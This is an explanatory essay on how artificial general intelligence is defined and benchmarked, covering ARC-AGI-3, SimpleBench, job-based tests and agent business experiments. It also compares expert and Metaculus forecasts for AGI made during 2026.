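Moravec's paradox is easy to exaggerate, because people remember the surprising cases. Adding up a shopping bill is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Machine learning has also changed the pattern, because a program can learn to recognise a cup from pictures without anyone writing down how. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, but that self-driving cars, which depend heavily on perception, are now in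 use on a mass scale. Moravec described what engineers found hard in the 1980s, and some of it has proved easier than he expected.

### Ten kinds of ability

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed a way to score ordinary competence. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most modern IQ tests draw on this theory. Each domain is worth 10 points, and an AI needs all 100 to count as AGI.

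Many of the items are very easy for people, such as "Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread?" Others test whether the AI can remember the gist of a story, work out what another person believes, or keep to a user's preferences over time without a reminder.

These were the scores of two OpenAI models, both of which newer systems have since overtaken.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
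|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Each conversation started afresh unless a separate program supplied notes from earlier ones.

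Adding up the scores hides gaps like this, because a system could reach 90 points with no long-term memory at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate in every domain, and compares ways of combining the scores that differ by an exponent, p. The usual formula of this kind, for ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

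When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. Weak domains lower the score more when p is smaller. GPT-5 scores 49 per cent when p is ½, and its score falls to 0 as p approaches 0 because of the missing memory.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that neither the average nor the strictest formula gives the right score. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories of facts or events, although his IQ stayed above average and he could hold a conversation. With full marks in the other nine domains and zero for storing memories, he would score 90 per cent on the average and 0 on the strictest formula. He needed care for the rest of his life, so 90 per cent seems too high, but few people who met him would have said he had no general intelligence.

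*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the ten-domain definition for stating exactly which people it uses for comparison, but notes that it leaves open whether an AI may wait for a prompt before showing each ability. This matters for everyday reasoning, where people often have to notice a problem before they can solve it. For example, a cook needs to notice a pan fire without being told, as well as know how to put it out.

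### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a test should present problems that the test-taker has not practised. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its first two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average in the first set and about five minutes in the second.

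In March 2026, the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in the form of small games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoid words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. In one game, code-named tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. Nobody tells the player that it is a maze, what the guards do or how to win.

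ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and that the foundation did not choose them for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an AI completes the level in a actions, its score is

(h / a)²

up to a cap. An AI that takes 80 actions when the baseline is 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 400 gets 1 per cent. *Schema* (2026) adds that later levels count for more in a game's total. Thinking costs nothing, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

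Leading models scored below 1 per cent in March, but GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent in September. In one setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

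The baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent. Someone who played at the median pace but failed the last of six levels would lose more than a sixth of the marks.

A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7 per cent this way, and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard setup, which also gives the fairest comparison between companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remembered their last few moves and what they had been thinking. Most would have done worse if they had lost everything they hadn't written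 down.

The games may also test perception more than their designers intended. The foundation says the difficulty should lie in reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well a system does. A person sees a wall with a gap in it at a glance, but a model that receives the grid as 4,096 numbers first has to work out which numbers belong to the same object. Some failures in the spring may therefore have come from poor perception rather than poor reasoning.

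The foundation had argued in its paper that language models reason well only where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans is too strong. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Only about one in ten succeeds when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but most succeed when it concerns the drinking age. Astra's results also weaken the claim about language models, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games.

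### Ice cubes in a frying pan

SimpleBench tests common sense with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. In one published example, Beth drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is frying, and test-takers must choose how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because the cubes have melted, though the question includes enough numbers to calculate that she used 20.

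OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent on SimpleBench in late 2024, compared with 83.7 per cent for people, according to an earlier version of the leaderboard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4 per cent. The introduction on the SimpleBench website still says that people beat every model and gives Claude Fable's 81.9 per cent as the best score, but it does not reflect the latest scores. Tabbit lists 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

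These scores are too close to the human one to show that the models are ahead. The human score is based on 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Even if we treat every answer as independent, its margin of error is about five percentage points, and a different nine people could easily have scored higher or lower. The comparison does show that a very large gap has disappeared in about two years.

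Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page notes that the questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people. A score of 41.7 per cent therefore shows that people who looked for o1-preview's mistakes could find them, not that it got most everyday questions wrong. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

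By December 2026, the leading models had closed most of the measured gap on both tests. The scores with an adapter are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | Human comparison | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with adapter | 100%, for completing every level at the median pace | 97.7% (Fable 5.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 99.1% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
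| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 100%, by the same definition | 81.2% (Fable 5.2) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 49.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| SimpleBench | 83.7%, from nine people | 86.6% (Fable 5.1) | 86.5% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an older model) |

These results support the view of Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors that current models already qualify as AGI, but the tests cover only part of everyday reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. It notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive but expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thinks the key question is how robust its new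 abilities are.

### Learning a job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera, proposed a test that would answer part of Marcus's question. In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of remote work and reveals nothing about it in advance. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a web browser and video calls. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. An AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

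Ng dislikes fixed lists of questions because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, and because each list covers only a small part of intelligence. He also thinks Turing's original test rewards the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on that test, programs did well partly by imitating human typing errors.

Call-centre work would test several everyday abilities together. The operator has to follow a company's rules, work out what an upset customer wants, admit to not knowing something, and still apply a correction two days later. But performance in one job is weak evidence of breadth, so a convincing result would need many judges and many kinds of work. The standard is also uncertain because the judge chooses the job. A judge who chose theoretical physics could make the test close to a breakthrough test, so Ng would need to limit it to jobs that an ordinary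 person could learn in the time available.

Existing experiments on longer tasks resemble parts of Ng's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement shows the model doing errands such as searching for a paediatrician and booking an appointment at a vehicle-licensing office. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that require operating a computer, the model scored 72.6 per cent and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent and taken roughly 75 minutes.

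That is clear progress, but the score also shows why reliability matters. If it is the chance of completing each task, and the tasks are independent, a model that attempted twelve in an eight-hour day would complete them all on about 2 per cent of days. At 99 per cent per task, it would do so on 89 per cent of days. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them, which this simple calculation leaves out.

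Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has run longer experiments with real money. In April 2026 it put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread. On others it ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

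Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text that the model could consider at once. When old orders dropped out of it, Mona forgot that it had placed them. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory would lead us to expect this weakness. Mona also planned badly, since a person with a poor memory would start keeping a stock list after the second delivery of gloves. The leading models have improved since then, and Astra's careful notes in the ARC games suggest that it might do better. But those games are limited evidence because they take minutes, while managing a café requires remembering what happened last month.

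In a newer experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. It had to sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

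All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business. Astra sold nothing and came first, with an average loss of $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, and Andon Labs thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

The losses are hard to interpret without results from people working under the same rules. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days, and many sensible adults would also have decided to keep the $1,000. Starting a profitable company in 77 hours is not an everyday skill. Mona's mistake with the gloves is better evidence against everyday competence, because almost any adult who had worked in a café would have avoided it.

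### When a test becomes too easy

People often complain that researchers replace tests of everyday reasoning as soon as AI does well on them. ARC-AGI-1 remained a serious challenge from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by November 2026 the leading models scored about 95 per cent on it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which produces the tests, itself calls the gap it measures a "moving target". A sceptic could say that the foundation will always find a new puzzle on which AI does badly, and so will always conclude that AGI hasn't arrived.

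Chollet replies that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, replacing tests has an end point, and each saturated test is progress towards it. As with tests of discovery, changing the test is reasonable if the new one still measures what ordinary people can do.

His rule has its own problem, because the result depends on how hard people look for failures. If an AI matched people on 999,999 everyday tasks out of a million, a puzzle designer could still build a whole test around the last one. Drawing tasks at random from ordinary life and counting the failures would be better. There is no agreed list of ordinary tasks, but even a rough sample of what adults did last week would be less biased than a collection of puzzles that models are known to fail.

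The next version may no longer measure everyday reasoning. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and that the test will require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. If ordinary people can pass it, it will test the small inventions that everyone makes, such as using a chair to hold a door open, but if only exceptional people can, it will be another test of the ability to make breakthroughs.

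### Practice and leaked questions

Leakage affects tests of everyday reasoning too. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on earlier ARC puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the puzzles' colour code, so it had evidently seen many of the puzzles in training.

The model may not have seen the actual test questions, but the foundation is more concerned that a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few test questions would be unfamiliar.

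For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released only 25 games to the public. It keeps 55 for its own tests of companies' models and another 55 for competitions. To test a company's model, it normally has to send the games to that company's servers, so they could still leak. The competition is a useful check because the winning programs can run offline. The best scored 72.6 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal. A program can therefore do well on these games without having seen them, although the competitors knew the format and could practise on the public games.

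Practice doesn't necessarily disqualify an AI. Many of the human players had surely spent years playing video games, and their scores still counted. Practice becomes a problem when it replaces the ability that the test is supposed to measure, as when a student memorises the answers to an eye chart. Ng's approach handles this better than a fixed test because a judge can invent a new job each time. But it costs more, and two judges may set jobs of very different difficulty.

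### Whose everyday life?

A "typical adult" is not a precise standard, and an AI's score can depend on which people researchers compare it with. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that the original baseline for each level was the second-best human player. The foundation replaced it with the median player because it gave too much weight to luck. Suppose the second-best player needed 30 actions, the median player 45 and an AI 60. The AI would score 25 per cent under the old baseline and 56 per cent under the new one.

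The change in scoring can't explain the models' progress since March. Even if the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the new rule would at most quadruple a score, so a score below 1 per cent would stay below 4 per cent.

Readers can also misunderstand the claim that "humans" can solve 100 per cent of a test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that, for ARC-AGI-2, the claim meant that at least two of the roughly nine or ten people who tried each puzzle had solved at least part of it. The post's author knew of nobody who had solved all 120 puzzles in the set used to rank AI systems. If we required an AI to solve every puzzle, we would be comparing it with the best answer from a group of people on each one.

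Test scores also depend on culture. The ten-domain definition gives common sense only 2 points out of 100. Besides the question about sandwiches, it includes items on the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the Congress of Vienna and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would struggle with these items, and a Korean engineer who is as intelligent as an American one might still do badly on the section about English punctuation. ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of this problem by leaving out language and symbols, though someone who had never used a computer would still be at a disadvantage.

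Testers can reduce the problem by describing the people in the sample and publishing the full range of their scores. The choice of people also matters little when the gap between them and the model is large. In 2024, o1-preview was about 40 points behind people on SimpleBench, and no reasonable choice of adults would have closed that gap. The best models are now within a few points, so the choice matters much more.

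There is also the question of whether everyday ability includes the body. Cooking, cleaning and getting a child into a coat are about as ordinary as tasks can be. Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that this removes six of the 16 broad abilities in a standard version of the theory, which include smell, touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes the other way and calculates a system's generality as

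G = ½ × (average cognitive score) + ½ × (sensorimotor score)

A program with perfect reasoning and no body would score only 50 per cent. The same formula would cut a person's generality score by up to half if they became paralysed, even though they could reason as well as before. This is a strong reason not to make physical skill part of general intelligence. But a test can still include questions about the physical world, such as how to carry a full tray through a swinging door. Anyone who includes physical skill in the definition should say so, because AGI would then not exist as long as robots struggled in an untidy room, however well language models reasoned.

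### Failing at simple things and changing the world

Some people think the debate about simple mistakes misses what matters. An AI that orders too many napkins might still design a new drug or find security flaws in half the world's software. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that its businesses lost money. Governments would be foolish to ignore such a system just because it failed a test of common sense.

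This is a good argument against using everyday reasoning to measure AI's importance, but not against using it to measure generality. A technology can transform the world without being intelligent, as steam engines did. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly say that their definition concerns human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

The two questions overlap in practice because unreliability limits what a system can do alone. A mathematician can let a model fail a thousand times if Lean picks out the one correct proof. A café has no such checker, and the owner pays for every box of gloves the model orders. An AI that fails at simple things can therefore have enormous effects where mistakes are easy to catch, while people still have to supervise it in work that is far more ordinary.

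## How much does the choice of test change the forecast?

Expert forecasts from 2026 don't follow the usual pattern, in which people who set an easier test for AGI expect AI to pass it sooner. One large panel put AGI around 2050 under a definition that requires no great discovery, while Demis Hassabis, who uses the Einstein test, expected AGI by about 2029. Different definitions can't explain that gap, because Hassabis has the harder test and the earlier date. He and the panel must also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

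### Forecasts from 2026

Greg Brockman's date is the earliest, since he thinks AGI has more or less arrived. At a press briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, as Information Age reports in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Scientific discovery played little part in his argument.

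Two Australian researchers rejected the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that AGI has no stable definition or measure by which to judge Astra. A long search that found no such tasks would refute Walsh, but Johnson's objection would stand until people agreed on what to test for.

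On 25 November, Shane Legg gave a 65 per cent chance that minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028, up from 50 per cent about a year earlier. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years.

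The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the term AGI and predicts what AI will be able to do. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

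The much later date of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel surveys AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

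The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or about 40 per cent. Under the same assumption, the experts' 75 per cent date is 2065, and a rough interpolation puts the year in which the overall chance reaches 50 per cent at about 2057. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

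A footnote to the same results describes the standard differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a panellist who used that standard would reasonably have chosen a later year.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What must exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | September | AI that is "generally smarter than humans" | Roughly now |
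| Legg | 25 November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| LEAP experts | April–May | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### Disagreement about the pace

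If every system that passes a hard test would also pass an easy one, then for any year t

P(hard test passed by t) ≤ P(easy test passed by t).

This rule applies only to forecasts by the same person, so comparing two people's forecasts can show where they disagree about more than definitions. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also be a minimal AGI. Lifland and colleagues must therefore give minimal AGI at least the 35 to 65 per cent they give the harder goal, and probably much more. Legg gives minimal AGI 65 per cent. Lifland and colleagues appear to expect faster progress than he does, or at least a much shorter wait between the two levels.

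The same comparison works for Hassabis and the LEAP experts. An AI that matched the best humans at every mental ability would beat nine out of ten professionals at office work, so it would meet the panel's definition unless it cost too much to run. So Hassabis should expect the panel's kind of AGI around 2029 too, about 20 years before the panel does.

Timing explains some of this difference. The panel answered before Astra's release and the autumn's proofs, and AI had nearly reached one of the panel's end-of-year forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

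Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years also took up to three times as long, AGI as he defines it could arrive as late as 2035, still well before 2050. But Todd mostly scored predictions about benchmarks and company revenue, which measure much less than the full range of human abilities.

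People can agree about the pace of benchmark progress and still forecast very different dates for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date was at one point around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. An important difference is how well they think benchmark scores reflect real ability. Higher scores won't settle that dispute, because Erdil can accept them and still doubt that they matter much.

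### The same forecasters under two definitions

The effect of a definition is easier to see when the same community makes forecasts under two of them. Since 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus has hosted a question on "weakly general" AI, which Metaculus (2023) defines by tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete. A single system must do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test
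- answer 90 per cent of a set of common-sense questions about what a word in a sentence refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

A second question covers "general" AI and also changes the comparison group, since its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". Here the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and sound, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, do well in exams across dozens of subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Neither question requires a scientific discovery. Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass all of these harder tests and still not work independently enough to replace human employees.

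| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | No matching figure | 15 April 2030 |

The 2025 figures come from Anthony's question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the next from Metaculus's list of AI questions, and the latest from Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The harder definition added more than five and a half years to the forecast in October 2025, but only about three years and two months in the middle row. Over the whole period, the date for general AI also moved forward by about three years and two months, so forecasters' changing views about progress shifted the date about as much as the choice of definition did.

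The date for weakly general AI hardly moved, which is odd given how quickly models were improving. The question's detailed conditions may be one reason. The system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model that has read most of the web has probably seen far more. Somebody also has to run all the tests on one system. Forecasters may be predicting when everyone will agree that these conditions have been met, rather than when AI will have the ability.

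Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligence about 28 months later. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date they then gave for general AI. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add exactly and fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But the order makes sense if forecasters think robots will be slow to learn to build model cars, since an AI could then exceed human thinking before it met the definition of general AI.

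Wording can change a forecast even when the tests are nearly the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50 per cent date was 2116.

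Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The 69-year gap is therefore not a prediction that automating every occupation will take 69 years longer than automating every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different participants. Those asked about labour had first considered particular occupations, which may have made them think of the practical difficulties. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* combines the answers as if they answered a single question and gets 2073, but that average doesn't show how unsettled the researchers' views were.

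### The Riemann hypothesis arrived early

Forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were badly wrong even though everyone agreed on what would count as one. In July 2026 the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s, and it was still 2035 just before Levent Alpöge announced his proof with Claude on 20 November. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters rarely update their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those entries suggested. But expert opinion was no better. Häggström reports that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the announcement.

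People had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics more generally. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The LEAP experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were closer, giving AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7 per cent by December 2027.

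Claude also did badly. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave an estimate of 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. According to Mowshowitz, its main mistake was to overlook that the person might be asking because the proof already existed.

Within days of the proof, the chance implied by betting markets that another mathematical problem, P versus NP, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent had been too low but that the markets had overreacted.

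Its effect on forecasts of AGI is harder to find, because several prominent forecasters had already brought their dates forward. Lifland and colleagues did so ten days before the announcement, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate. On 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported other changes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030. The Metaculus date for general AI moved forward by about seven months between the middle and bottom rows of the table, but METR's report also came out in that period.

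Metaculus forecasters had little reason to change their date much after the proof about prime numbers, because the criteria don't include solving open problems and the proof doesn't help a robot build a car, which they do include. The proof also doesn't satisfy Hassabis, who wants AI to pose great questions as well as answer them. It matters most to people who define AGI by intellectual work at the highest level.

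Häggström thinks it matters for another reason. He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may soon be able to improve itself. One reply is that the hypothesis turned out to be easier to prove than people thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, accepts this but says that finding much better AI algorithms might also be easier than people thought. His answer is a good reason not to dismiss the proof, but it doesn't establish that AI research will be as easy, because testing a new way of training AI may require expensive experiments.

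Forecasters were much more accurate about the economy than about mathematics. Todd notes that most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Someone who defines AGI by its effect on work therefore has less reason to bring their forecast date forward than someone who defines it by the ability to do difficult mathematics.

### A bet that includes discovery

In December 2024, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on tasks that range from everyday reasoning to breakthroughs. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If judges decide that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one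 that Marcus chooses. As an ordinary bet, this would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91 per cent.

Four of the tasks are ones that ordinary adults might manage, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Two require expert ability, in legal writing and programming. The other four are at the limit of what people can do:

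- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

An AI could meet the terms of the bet without making any discovery, because the bet allows it to fail two tasks. If it managed the first six, it would need any two of the last four, so formal proofs and a brilliant screenplay would be enough. Under the bet, a breakthrough is useful evidence but isn't required.

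In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. That forecast is nearly two years old, and the bet was still open in December 2026. AI has since written very long formal proofs, but the judges may want it to succeed with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. They would also have to decide whether the Riemann proof counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The task also allows "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge guided the early work on that proof. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this condition better because OpenAI's model found the argument on its own.

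### What depends on the label?

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Its original agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights only to pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They later removed the AGI condition altogether, so saying that AGI had arrived would no longer cost Microsoft anything. Siegler recounts that when reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

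The AGI label doesn't decide how governments treat a model either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, explains that the American review of Astra before its release was voluntary. The European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. European law has stricter rules for the most powerful "general-purpose" models, but it identifies them mainly by the computing power used in training, and a model can belong to this group without being an AGI.

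The definition could matter more for promises about safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Suppose a rival had a 65 per cent chance of building minimal AGI in that time, but only a 20 per cent chance of building a system that could discover relativity. By that trigger, OpenAI would have to help the rival if minimal AGI counted as AGI, but could keep competing if AGI had to be able to discover relativity.

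### Danger and disruption can come first

An AI can be dangerous without making scientific breakthroughs. Constantin reports that OpenAI concluded Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and blocked access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The company would have needed these precautions whether or not Astra was an AGI. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raise their safety standards. That could be before his own date for AGI.

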